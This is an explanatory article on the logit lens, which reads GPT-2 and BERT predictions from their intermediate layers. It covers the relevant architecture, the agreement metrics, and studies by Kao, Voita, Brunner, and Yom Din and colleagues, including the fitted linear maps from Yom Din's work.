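# Reading the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and BERT with the logit lens: what early predictions show

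## How a hidden state becomes a prediction

The logit lens is a method for reading a prediction out of a language model partway through its computation. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT are two early, much-studied examples. Both pass a text through a stack of layers and turn only the last layer's result into a prediction. The lens applies that final step, unchanged, to the result of an earlier layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and tested it on GPT-2. Later work refined it, and Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues reported in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) that GPT-2 and BERT often predict their final output in early layers. How much such a reading reveals about the way a model reaches its output depends on what the remaining layers do to that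 earlier layer's result.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

GPT-2 and BERT are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which stores one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. BERT also adds a third vector, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, and a position's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer's update.

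Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block computes, for each position, a weighted average of vectors derived from the positions it has access to, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything a hidden state reflects about the rest of the sentence came through attention in some layer. The model adds each block's output to its input through what is called a residual connection, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

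At the end of the stack, the output layer gives every vocabulary token a score, the logit. In the simplest case the logit is the dot product of the final hidden state with an output vector for that token: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities,

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Softmax preserves order, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. That token is the final prediction, whether or not it is the right word.

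Layer normalisation is the remaining component, and for the logit lens it matters a good deal. It brings a vector to a standard scale:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that scale and shift each entry. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes layer normalization as a simple and effective way to make training more stable. GPT-2 and BERT both use it, but in different places.

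### How GPT-2 and BERT differ

GPT-2 predicts the next token, so the hidden state at each position must end up encoding a guess about the token one step to the right. Each position attends only to itself and to positions on its left. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained the model in four sizes in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, from 12 layers with hidden states of 768 numbers to 48 layers with hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

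In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to fill in gaps in text. They chose 15% of the positions in each training text at random and had the model predict the original tokens there. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. Because the original token is usually hidden, BERT's attention can run in both directions without giving away the answer. The model comes in two sizes, one with 12 layers of width 768 and one with 24 layers of width 1,024, and has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. The larger BERT has the same depth and width as the second-smallest GPT-2.

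Early readings start from different information in the two tasks. In GPT-2, the hidden state at a position begins as the embedding of the current token, which already carries some information about what may follow. After "San", for example, guessing "Francisco" takes little other context. Yom Din and colleagues read BERT only at mask positions, where the starting token is always the same. The initial state there differs between texts only in its position and sentence markers, so any information about the missing word must come in through attention.

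The placement of normalisation separates the models further. In GPT-2, Radford and colleagues put it at the input of each block. With $x$ for the vector that enters a layer, $a$ for the vector after attention and $x'$ for the one that leaves the layer, the computation in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, part of a widely used open software library, is

$$a = x+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),\qquad x' = a+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(a)).$$

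BERT follows the original transformer design and normalises after each addition, as Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert* shows:

$$a = \mathrm{LN}(x+\mathrm{Attn}(x)),\qquad x' = \mathrm{LN}(a+\mathrm{FFN}(a)).$$

GPT-2 uses an arrangement called pre-norm, which normalises only the copy of the vector that enters each block. The layers change the residual stream itself only by adding to it, and *Peri-LN* (2025) likens this path to a "highway" through the model. BERT uses post-norm, which normalises the stream itself twice in every layer. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed mathematically that, as a result, the expected scale of the hidden states stays constant across the layers of a post-norm model but grows linearly with depth in a pre-norm model. GPT-2 therefore needs one more normalisation after its last layer, to bring the accumulated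 sum back to a standard scale before the output layer converts it into token scores. Pre-norm is now the standard choice, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), so GPT-2 resembles current models more closely than BERT does in this respect.

The output layers differ too, although both models reuse their input embeddings as output vectors. GPT-2 normalises the final hidden state and takes its dot product with each output vector. BERT's masked-language-model head first passes the final hidden state through a learned matrix and a nonlinear function, then normalises the result, takes the dot products, and adds a learned constant for each token. One can therefore compare a normalised GPT-2 hidden state directly with the token vectors, without the trained nonlinear layer that BERT applies first.

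### The formula

Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $u_j$ for everything that layer $j$ adds to the residual stream, attention and feed-forward output together. Because GPT-2's stream grows only by addition, its state after the last layer $L$ is

$$h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1}+u_{\ell+2}+\dots+u_L .$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use this decomposition to say exactly what the logit lens does. With $\mathrm{LN}_f$ for the final normalisation and $W_U$ for the matrix of output vectors, the model's real logits are

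$$\mathrm{LN}_f\big(h_\ell + u_{\ell+1}+\dots+u_L\big)\,W_U ,$$

and the logit lens sets all the later updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LN}_f(h_\ell)\,W_U .$$

The reading thus gives the logits that the output layer would produce at this position if no later layer added anything. In the actual run, later layers do add updates, and these depend on $h_\ell$ because each layer computes its update from the state it receives, with its attention block also drawing on other positions. The sum of $h_\ell$ and the later updates is exact, but it does not divide the model's work into a part finished at layer $\ell$ and a part done afterwards.

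In the full model, the final normalisation divides the whole sum by the standard deviation of $h_L$. The lens instead divides $h_\ell$ by its own standard deviation, which is typically smaller because the stream grows with depth. This makes an early state larger than its share in the final sum, so the probabilities can be more confident than that share would justify. In the Hugging Face code for GPT-2, the last entry in the list of hidden states has already gone through $\mathrm{LN}_f$ and the earlier entries have not, so applying $\mathrm{LN}_f$ to the whole list normalises the last state twice.

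The plain sum fails for BERT because every layer rescales the stream after adding to it, so an early state is rescaled many times before it reaches the end. If we define $u_j$ as the difference between successive hidden states, the equation for $h_L$ still holds trivially, but each "update" then mixes what the layer added with the effect of its normalisations on everything already there. We can still apply the lens directly by feeding $h_\ell$ at the mask position into the masked-language-model head as if it were $h_L$. Belrose and colleagues say that their method and the logit lens suit pre-norm models best, since those are "more unambiguously iterative".

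Much of the lens's appeal is that it needs no training. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to extract some property from hidden states. In *Lenses*, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out that a probe needs a set of labels chosen in advance, such as parts of speech, and its results may not reflect what the model does in its original task. The logit lens stays within that task because it reuses the model's own prediction head.

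The architecture does not guarantee that the lens's output makes sense. *Interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. No information would be lost, but the output vectors would no longer fit the intermediate states, and the lens would return noise. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 might not behave like this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the vector unchanged, which tends to keep all layers in one coordinate system. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights during training, which favors many small changes over one large change. As a rough illustration, a single change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while splitting it into four steps of size ¼ reduces the total penalty to ¼. The blogger presents this explanation as plausible but not proven. Yom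 Din and colleagues are more critical of the assumption that all layers operate in the same space, so they fit a linear map between layers.

### An example in two dimensions

A toy model with three tokens and two-dimensional hidden states shows the mechanics. Let the output vectors be the = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1) and sat = (−1, 0), and leave normalisation out. (In two dimensions it would destroy the example: subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns every vector with unequal entries into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1).)

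Suppose the hidden state after some early layer is (2, 1). The dot products give logits of 2 for "the", 1 for "cat" and −2 for "sat". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the logit lens prediction at this layer is "the".

A later layer adds the update (−1.5, 2), making the final state (0.5, 3). The logits are then 0.5, 3 and −0.5, and the probabilities are about 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03, so the final prediction is "cat".

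| | State or update | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, early state | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Contribution of the later update | (−1.5, 2) | −1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Logits, final state | (0.5, 3) | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Probabilities, early state | | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Probabilities, final state | | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The first two rows add up to the third. The lens computes the first row correctly but leaves out the second, and even a careful reading of the state (2, 1) would not reveal the coming update towards "cat". A later attention block may fetch the relevant word from elsewhere in the sentence, or the early state may already determine the update in a form that the output vectors do not pick up. The lens gives the same reading in both cases.

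### Measuring the gap between an early and a final reading

Studies of the lens usually compare the distribution $q$ read at an intermediate layer with the model's final distribution $p$ over many positions. They commonly use four measures to do this.

Yom Din and colleagues define Precision@k as the average score over all tested positions, where a position scores 1 if the top token of $q$ is among the $k$ most probable tokens of $p$ and 0 otherwise. In the toy example, the early top token, "the", is second in the final distribution, so the position scores 0 for $k=1$ and 1 for $k=2$.

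Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the final distribution gives to the early top token:

$$-\log p\big(\arg\max_v q(v)\big).$$

For "the" this is −ln 0.074, or about 2.6. A low value means the model's final output gave the early guess a fairly high probability, even if another token ranked first.

Rank is the position of the final prediction in the early layer's distribution, so "cat" has rank 2 at the early layer. *Interpreting GPT* plots rank because looking only at the top token hides partial progress. A layer that ranks the final prediction third out of 50,257 tokens has placed it above nearly every other token, but still counts as a miss under Precision@1.

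The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions in full:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. In the example it is about 0.95 with natural logarithms, but about 1.31 with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, so it is not symmetric. It also violates the triangle inequality, as *interpreting GPT* acknowledges in an addendum written after comments from readers. It is therefore not a distance, and its values at successive layers do not measure the length of a path from input to output.

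Belrose and colleagues also use the same formula to measure bias, meaning a consistent tendency of the early readings to favor certain tokens. They average the probabilities over a large body of text, separately for the early layer and the final one, and then take the divergence between the two averages. A layer can be wrong at every position and still have no bias in this sense if its errors cancel out.

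All these measures compare a layer's prediction with the model's final output rather than with the correct word, so a layer can score perfectly on a text where the model gets every word wrong.

### Three meanings of "settled early"

The claim that a prediction settles early can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest is early agreement: the top token at an intermediate layer equals the final prediction. Precision@1 is simply the share of positions where this holds at a given layer. Saturation demands more, namely that the agreement also holds at every later layer. Take a model with six layers and suppose that the lens returns these top tokens:

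| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | the | Paris | the | Paris | Paris | Paris |

Early agreement first occurs at layer 2, but saturation occurs at layer 4, because the reading goes back to "the" at layer 3. Two studies of the same computation would therefore report different depths if one recorded the first match and the other recorded the start of the unbroken run. The top token is "Paris" at both layer 2 and layer 4, so only the later layers show which one marks saturation. This makes it hard to stop the computation as soon as the answer is stable. Early readings can also match the final prediction without drawing on the context. If they favour common words such as "the", they will match whenever the final prediction happens to be "the".

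The strongest meaning is that the output no longer depends on the later layers, but saturation does not establish this. Suppose that the logit of "Paris" is 2 points above that of "the" after layer 4, that layer 5 adds 3 points to the lead, and that layer 6, the last layer, subtracts 4. The lead is then 2, 5 and 1 after the three layers, so "Paris" stays on top and the prediction is saturated at layer 4. If we remove the update from layer 5 and keep the one from layer 6 as it was, the lead becomes 2 − 4 = −2 and the model outputs "the", so the original prediction still depends on layer 5.

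For GPT-2, the lens has a limited connection to this strongest meaning. The logit lens sets all later updates to zero, so early agreement at a layer shows that removing every later layer at once, at that one position, would leave the top token unchanged. In the example, "Paris" still leads by 2 points when layers 5 and 6 are dropped together. This doesn't show what happens when only one later layer changes, and it concerns only which token ranks first, whose probability may still change a great deal. It also doesn't measure effects at other positions. Later layers at one position supply information that attention carries to other positions, so they can matter for the next words of a text even where they contribute nothing to the current one.

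To test whether a model depends on the features a probe reads, researchers need to change hidden states or remove components and then record the output. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that any interpretation of a network should be tested this way. They consider such tests especially important for probes, because a probe can learn to rely on features that don't contribute to the model's performance.

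## Applying the output layer directly to earlier layers

Researchers decoded intermediate layers with a model's own output layer before the method had a name. In January 2020, seven months before the blog post *interpreting GPT* appeared, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied BERT's pretrained masked-language-model head to the hidden states of every layer. A reader of the blog post later pointed to the paper and called its technique essentially the same. However, Kao and colleagues checked whether BERT's layers still encode the input words, while the blogger compared GPT-2's layers with the model's final prediction.

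### Recovering visible words from BERT

During training, BERT's head only receives states from the last layer. Kao and colleagues also applied it to the states of every other layer, without further training, and recorded the top token at each position. They left every word of their test sentences visible, because people who adapt BERT to a practical task also give it complete sentences. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the input token at that position. The texts came from three public datasets: movie reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs for testing logical inference (SNLI) and questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD 2.0). They also tested ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights.

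In most of these models, the head recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers. It did worse at layer 0, which holds the embeddings before any layer has changed them. It also did worse in the 24-layer BERT-large, where the early layers scored especially low. Fine-tuning (further training on one of the tasks) affected the readings only at the last few layers.

Kao and colleagues report the readings at every layer of a 12-layer BERT for one review sentence, "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements." The table shows every third layer, and only the parts of the sentence with a wrong reading in at least one of those layers. It omits the marks BERT adds to word fragments.

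| Layer | it | ' | s | bittersweet | and | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nington | me | s | bittersweet | trix | fine |
| 3 | it | was | s | bittersweet | and | of |
| 6 | it | was | was | bittersweet | and | of |
| 9 | it | ' | s | bittersweet | and | of |
| 12 | . | ' | s | sadseet | and | of |

At layer 0 the head already returns "lyrical", "mix" and "elements", but it turns "it", "and" and "of" into unrelated fragments. At layer 3 it decodes the apostrophe as "was", which is wrong but plausible after "it", so the surrounding words have evidently begun to influence the state. At layer 9 it reproduces the sentence exactly, but at the last layer its top token for "it" is a full stop, and "bittersweet" becomes "sadseet".

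The last row shows why the 80% figure does not measure early agreement. At the first word, layer 9 gives "it" and the final prediction is a full stop. Kao and colleagues count layer 9 as correct there, but Precision@1 would count it as a miss. Their accuracy can therefore be high at a layer whose readings differ from the model's final output. It can also fall at the last layer, which matches that output by definition.

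### Why a visible word is easier than a hidden one

The hidden state at a visible word starts from that word's own embedding, so the head can recover the word from a later layer as long as some trace of the embedding remains in a form it can decode. A mask position has no such trace of the missing word.

If BERT's layers changed nothing, the logit lens would give the same reading at every layer as at layer 0, where it got most of the review sentence right. But at a mask position, the prediction would be nearly the same for every sentence, since only the position and sentence markers would vary. High recovery of visible words therefore doesn't show that the layers do any predictive work.

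BERT's training complicates the comparison a little. Devlin and colleagues scored the model both at mask positions and at chosen positions where they had kept the original token or inserted a random one. These visible tokens made up 3% of all positions, half original and half random. A model that always copied the visible token would be right only about half the time at these positions. Checking the token against its context gives better results, which may be why the last layer sometimes overrides a good word, as it does with "bittersweet".

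A fitted map provides further evidence that BERT retains the identity of its input tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) passed 408 short texts, containing 21,723 tokens, through the 12-layer BERT. They first looked for the input embedding nearest to each hidden state. The hidden states stayed close to their own input embeddings up to layer 4, after which the share of correct matches fell roughly linearly. They then trained a linear map to estimate the input embedding from the hidden state, which still identified 93% of the tokens at the last layer. Their task was easier than that of Kao and colleagues in one respect, because the map only had to pick the right token from those in the same text, 58 on average, while BERT's head chooses from a vocabulary of about 30,000.

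Brunner and colleagues also applied each layer's map to the other layers. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12, while one trained on layer 12 identified 94% at that layer and did almost steadily better the earlier the layer. BERT's head is also a decoder trained only on the last layer, and it works on much earlier ones. The similarity is suggestive, although the map and the head learned different tasks.

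Kao and colleagues infer from their accuracy figures that "each layer does not change the input much". Brunner and colleagues' other measurements count against this. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input token, as a share of its total response to all tokens. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own at 30% of positions. Evidently, a state can absorb a lot of context and still contain enough information to identify the word it started from.

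Recovering tokens from unmasked sentences therefore does not show when BERT forms its predictions. Yom Din and colleagues later applied the output head at mask positions, where an early layer's match with the final output is evidence about a prediction.

### GPT-2, layer by layer

GPT-2's final prediction is for the next token, so a trace of the current token does not help an early reading match it. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, decoding the embedding before the first layer returns the current token. The layers have to move the state away from the current token to predict the next one.

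The blogger demonstrated this process on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-2 before that abstract existed, so the model could not have memorised it. The plots show every second layer for two consecutive stretches of ten tokens. The model also had the earlier part of the abstract as context.

The first type of plot shows the top token at each layer and outlines it wherever it matches the final prediction. Many early predictions are wrong but fit the context. After "GPT-3, an", the top tokens at some layers are "enormous" and "massive", while the abstract continues with "autoregressive". GPT-2's vocabulary splits that word into pieces, and after the piece "aut", an earlier layer completes it as "autoreceptor" before later layers predict the correct ending. After "model with 175", the top token is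 "million" at first, but the final prediction is a comma. The actual word is "billion", so the early prediction is closer in meaning to the right answer than the final one, yet every measure of agreement with the final prediction counts it as an error.

The blogger describes a common progression in such plots. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, such as "Garland" where nothing in the text suggests it. Later layers give shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style but little else. Better guesses follow, and the last layers refine them. Some of these phases are missing at some positions. The logit of the top token tends to rise steadily until a good guess appears.

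In the rank plots, the final prediction is already near the top by the middle layers at most positions in the passage, even where another token still ranks first. The KL divergence from the final distribution to each layer's distribution also shrinks fairly smoothly after the first layer. From this, the blogger concludes that GPT-2 has formed a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle of the network.

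However, the evidence consists of only twenty positions from one abstract and a few short texts that the blogger wrote or chose. The post reports no average over a larger body of text, so we can't tell from it how often GPT-2's readings agree with its output by a given layer, or whether they agree earlier for some kinds of token than for others. The accompanying notebook lets readers easily check the examples and try the lens on their own texts.

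### Copying and repetition

Two of the short texts go against the general pattern. In one, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice, so simply continuing the repetition would be enough to predict the second "plasma". GPT-2 does predict it, but the word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers and ranks poorly until then.

The blogger found this surprising because the pattern is plain in the text. But the prediction forms at the second "say", whose starting vector contains nothing about plasma, so attention has to bring the word over from its first occurrence. No reading at this position could contain it before the layer where that happens, and the lens may show it only some layers later, once the state encodes it as a candidate for the next token.

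The other text repeats itself exactly, as GPT-2's own output sometimes does. The correct continuation appears only in the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions.

Both examples show that the lens can detect a sharp change near the end of the network, on texts where a person can easily see the right answer. If the computation had stopped at the middle layers, the output after the second "say" would have been wrong. The examples don't show how common such late answers are.

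### Whether the first layer discards the input

The blogger's boldest claim was that GPT-2 converts its inputs into predictions at once and then refines them, rather than keeping the inputs and working on them gradually. Measured by KL divergence, the reading after the first layer looked far closer to the final output than the input did, and it hardly ever resembled the input token. The blogger connected this early conversion with a trade-off, in which the longer a position's state resembles the current token, the fewer layers remain to turn it into a prediction of the next one.

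Readers objected that the measure used in the plots, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, exaggerates the jump. Here $p$ is the final distribution and $q$ is the layer's reading. The divergence becomes very large when $q$ assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under $p$. This happens at the input, where the decoded distribution puts nearly all its probability on the current token, and the divergence in the blogger's plots is well above 30.

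A made-up example shows how misleading the subsequent drop can be. Suppose the first layer's reading puts half its probability on the current token and spreads the other half evenly over all 50,257 tokens, and suppose the final distribution puts everything on one different token. The divergence is then

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.5/50{,}257}\approx 11.5 .$$

The divergence falls from over 30 to 11.5 in a single layer, although the current token still has rank 1 and half of the probability. In the other direction, with the decoded input as $p$, the divergence is only about $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$.

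At the readers' suggestion, the blogger added plots that compare each layer with the input. These still show a fast change after the first layer, but a much smaller one. The plots also give the current token's rank in each layer's predictions. This rank often falls to the hundreds or thousands, which is low for a guess but still high in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The rank depends on the context as well as the token. For example, the ranks of three commas in the same passage change very differently across the layers. The first "plasma" in the copying example stays remarkably well ranked, and the blogger guessed that GPT-2 preserves rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. However, the post also contains a counterexample, since the tokens "G" and "PT" are not well preserved where they first occur.

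In the corrected results, GPT-2's early readings seldom look like the input, although many show a visible trace of it. Even a poor rank for the input token would not prove that the information was gone, since the lens detects only what the output vectors pick up. One reader proposed training a linear model to reconstruct the input from GPT-2's states. Brunner and colleagues had already done this for BERT and found far more information about the input than direct comparison with the embeddings had revealed.

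The sudden change may occur because the first layer is the first to use context. Another reader pointed out that an embedding holds information about a single word, while the first layer can draw on all the words before it as well. If the prediction depends mostly on context, we would expect the first layer to produce a large step towards it.

### How the training task changes the path

BERT and GPT-2 differ in training data and design as well as in task, so comparing them directly cannot isolate the effect of the task. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained 6-layer transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights on different tasks, including predicting the next token and filling in masked tokens. For each layer, they estimated the mutual information between a hidden state and the token at its position,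 which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

This is hard to calculate for vectors of 512 numbers. Voita and colleagues therefore collected five million hidden states belonging to the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters at each layer, and used the cluster labels in place of the vectors. To check the result, they took 1,000 occurrences of a word, added 9,000 occurrences of similar words, and measured how many of a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. The two methods gave very similar curves.

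In the next-token model, information about the current token decreased from layer to layer. The masked model also lost some of this information, but regained it in the top two layers when it processed unmasked text. Voita and colleagues call the stage of loss context encoding and the stage of recovery token reconstruction. A single position cannot regain lost information on its own, so they conclude that the additional information comes from the other words in the sentence.

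They also looked at positions in the masked model's input where they had replaced the original token with a random one. The visible token there differs from the correct answer, so recovering the input can be distinguished from predicting the original token. Information about the visible token declined with depth, and information about the original token increased. The next-token model also lost information about its input and gained information about its output, but the two processes were less distinct.

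For GPT-2, this supports a gradual move from the current token to the next, without the sudden loss that the blog post first proposed. The comparison is less straightforward for BERT. Brunner and colleagues found that tokens became harder to recover towards the last layer, and did not become easier to recover again at the top. However, their fitted map could use any linear trace of a token, even one that has little effect on which states lie close together. Voita and colleagues measured that closeness, so a token could fade on their measure and still be readable by the map. Voita and colleagues also used models half as deep as the smaller BERT and trained them on the text of a translation dataset, so the two stages need not appear in BERT in the same form.

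A commenter on the blog post cited *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a plain-language account of these experiments, and wondered whether the plasma example meant that a large enough next-token model also loses and then rebuilds the identity of its tokens. The example does not fit that description well, because Voita and colleagues traced a token's identity at its own position, while in the plasma text GPT-2 retrieves a word from an earlier position to predict it at a later one.

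### Why one output layer can read many layers

None of this explains why an output layer trained on the last hidden state should work on earlier ones. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons for a shared coordinate system, residual connections and weight decay, and both suggest that hidden states should change slowly from layer to layer. The blogger had therefore expected early layers to resemble the input, late layers to resemble the output, and middle layers to shift gradually between them. The abrupt first step did not fit this expectation, and some of it remains even in the corrected plots.

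The post also considers whether the input might remain in a form that the lens would read as a prediction. For example, a state might represent "plasma" as the kind of word that usually follows "plasma". The blogger doubts this because every layer would have to learn the translation separately, and because the earliest readings should then look like sensible guesses from a single word. They often do, but "Garland" does not.

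Kao and colleagues had already considered whether residual connections (which they call skip connections) and layer normalisation could explain their result. They thought not, because BERT-base and BERT-large have both features yet differ widely in how well the head reads their early layers. So these features don't guarantee a readable state, though residual connections may still be necessary for one. GPT-Neo, a later open model in the style of GPT-3, also has residual connections, and the plain lens gives poor readings on it.

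To test how similar the layers are, Kao and colleagues duplicated some of them. For example, they extended the 12-layer BERT to 15 layers by inserting a copy of each of the first three layers directly after the original. Every ALBERT layer has the same weights, so they lengthened that model by applying the layer more times. They then decoded the last state of the longer model without further training. If each layer needed its input in a different format, a second pass through the same layer should have ruined the result. Most models could still recover the input at a high rate, except ALBERT-xxlarge, and ALBERT-large still recovered about 80% at 50 layers.

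Like the original experiment, the test is limited because the model could always see the words it had to recover. Kao and colleagues then fine-tuned the lengthened models. This raised F1, a score for overlap with the correct answer, by about 1 point on SQuAD 2.0 and accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on SNLI, but hardly improved results on the movie reviews. Fine-tuning let each copy develop its own weights, so these gains come from a deeper, retrained model and are only indirect evidence about the original layers.

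*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested how similar layers are by skipping them or changing their order in BERT-large and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, then measuring the effect on performance. Skipping middle layers did much less damage than skipping early ones, which was catastrophic. Based on these results and the similarity of the hidden states, the study concludes that the middle layers seem to share one representation space, perhaps because of the residual connections, while the first and last few layers use a different one.

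This may help explain the puzzling results for BERT-large, which both studies examined. Its middle layers can share a format that its output layer decodes badly, because the output layer was trained to decode only the last layer. The logit lens works only if the format persists to the end of the network, or at least changes in ways that preserve the ranking of tokens, so similarity between neighbouring layers is not enough.

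Newer models show comparable boundaries. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), repeating layers 18 to 22 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B without retraining improved its accuracy on questions from six subject areas. Accuracy collapsed when the repeated or skipped block included layers from both sides of layer 6, where the similarity between hidden states also changed sharply. Kao and colleagues' duplication result thus extends to a current next-token model and its answers, but only for blocks that stay on one side of such a boundary.

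## Fitting a linear map from early layers to the last

The logit lens fails when a layer holds useful information in a format that the output layer cannot decode. For each earlier layer, Yom Din and colleagues used examples to fit a matrix that turns its hidden states into approximate final ones, then applied the output layer to the result. Their claim that GPT-2 and BERT often predict the final output in early layers is based on these corrected readings. Applying the output layer directly would have shown almost no agreement with the final output in BERT's early layers.

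### Undoing a rotation

The toy model with output vectors the = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1) and sat = (−1, 0) shows the kind of error a matrix can correct. Its early state (2, 1) gives "the" the highest logit. If the layer instead stored the same content rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees, as (−1, 2), the logits would be −1 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat", and the logit lens would return "cat". The final prediction in that example was also "cat", so the reading would count as early agreement, but only by accident.

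Turning the state back restores the original reading:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A researcher would not know the angle but could work out the matrix from pairs of states. Two pairs are enough here because only one matrix maps both (−1, 2) to (2, 1) and (−3, 0) to (0, 3). GPT-2's layers do more than rotate, so no single matrix fits every pair, and regression finds the matrix with the smallest total error.

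Part of the change in GPT-2 is rotation. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) fitted a matrix from each layer of the 36-layer GPT-2 to the last, using 128,000 tokens of web text, and computed the median angle by which each matrix rotates a state. They took the angles from the matrix's eigenvalues, which for the toy matrix are $i$ and $-i$ and give 90 degrees. The median rotation was 70.5 degrees from the input embeddings to the final states, and 46.3 degrees from the first layer's output to the final states. From the first layer's output back to the input embeddings, it was 56.2 degrees. This large rotation in the first layer agrees with the abrupt first step in the plots of *interpreting GPT*, but a good deal of rotation still remains after it for a fitted map to undo.

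### The regression and its data

For a source layer $\ell$ and a later target layer $m$, Yom Din and colleagues choose the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\sum_{s}\big\lVert A\,h_\ell^{(s)}-h_m^{(s)}\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $s$ runs over the training sentences and each sentence contributes the hidden states at one random position. To read a prediction from GPT-2, they set $m=L$ and decode the estimated final state as usual:

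$$\mathrm{LN}_f(A\,h_\ell)\,W_U .$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $A$ is the identity matrix. They use it as their baseline and call it id, and they call the fitted map mat.

Each pair of layers has one matrix, which is used for every token and position. Its input is the state at a single position, so any information about the context in its output must already be in that state. The matrix also encodes general regularities from its training data.

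Yom Din and colleagues used random sentences from Wikipedia, 9,000 for fitting and 3,000 for testing. They chose single sentences instead of whole documents to simplify the analysis. The main experiments cover the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 24-layer BERT. For BERT, they first replaced the token at the chosen position with the mask token.

The training set is small for the size of the matrix. In the 48-layer GPT-2, each of the 1,600 output numbers has its own 1,600 coefficients, estimated from 9,000 examples, so the matrix may fit some noise. Because the test sentences are separate, overfitting should lower the reported scores, and a larger training set might well have produced higher ones.

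The map has no constant term and is fitted only to match the final hidden state. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a constant and is trained to match the final probabilities instead, which takes much more computation. Yom Din and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the two methods.

### How well the map reconstructs later states

Before decoding any tokens, Yom Din and colleagues checked how close the estimated states come to the real ones. For each coordinate of the hidden state they computed

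$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_s (y_s-\hat y_s)^2}{\sum_s (y_s-\bar y)^2},$$

with $y_s$ for the true value in sentence $s$, $\hat y_s$ for the estimate and $\bar y$ for the average true value. They then averaged the scores over all coordinates. A perfect estimate scores 1. Always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

The fitted map scored higher than the identity map in both networks. The gap was especially wide in BERT, where the identity map failed completely between most layers. Yom Din and colleagues take this as a sign that every BERT block substantially changes the hidden states.

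A uniform shift in the estimates can lower $r^2$ as much as a loss of information. If the true values in three sentences are 1, 2 and 3 and the estimates are 11, 12 and 13, the estimates preserve every difference between the sentences, but $r^2$ is 1 − 300/2 = −149. BERT's normalisations shift and rescale the states by design, so the identity map could fail because of a change of scale as much as a change of content. The fitted map scores better with a single matrix for all sentences, which shows that at least part of the change is similar from one sentence to the next.

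### Agreement with the final prediction

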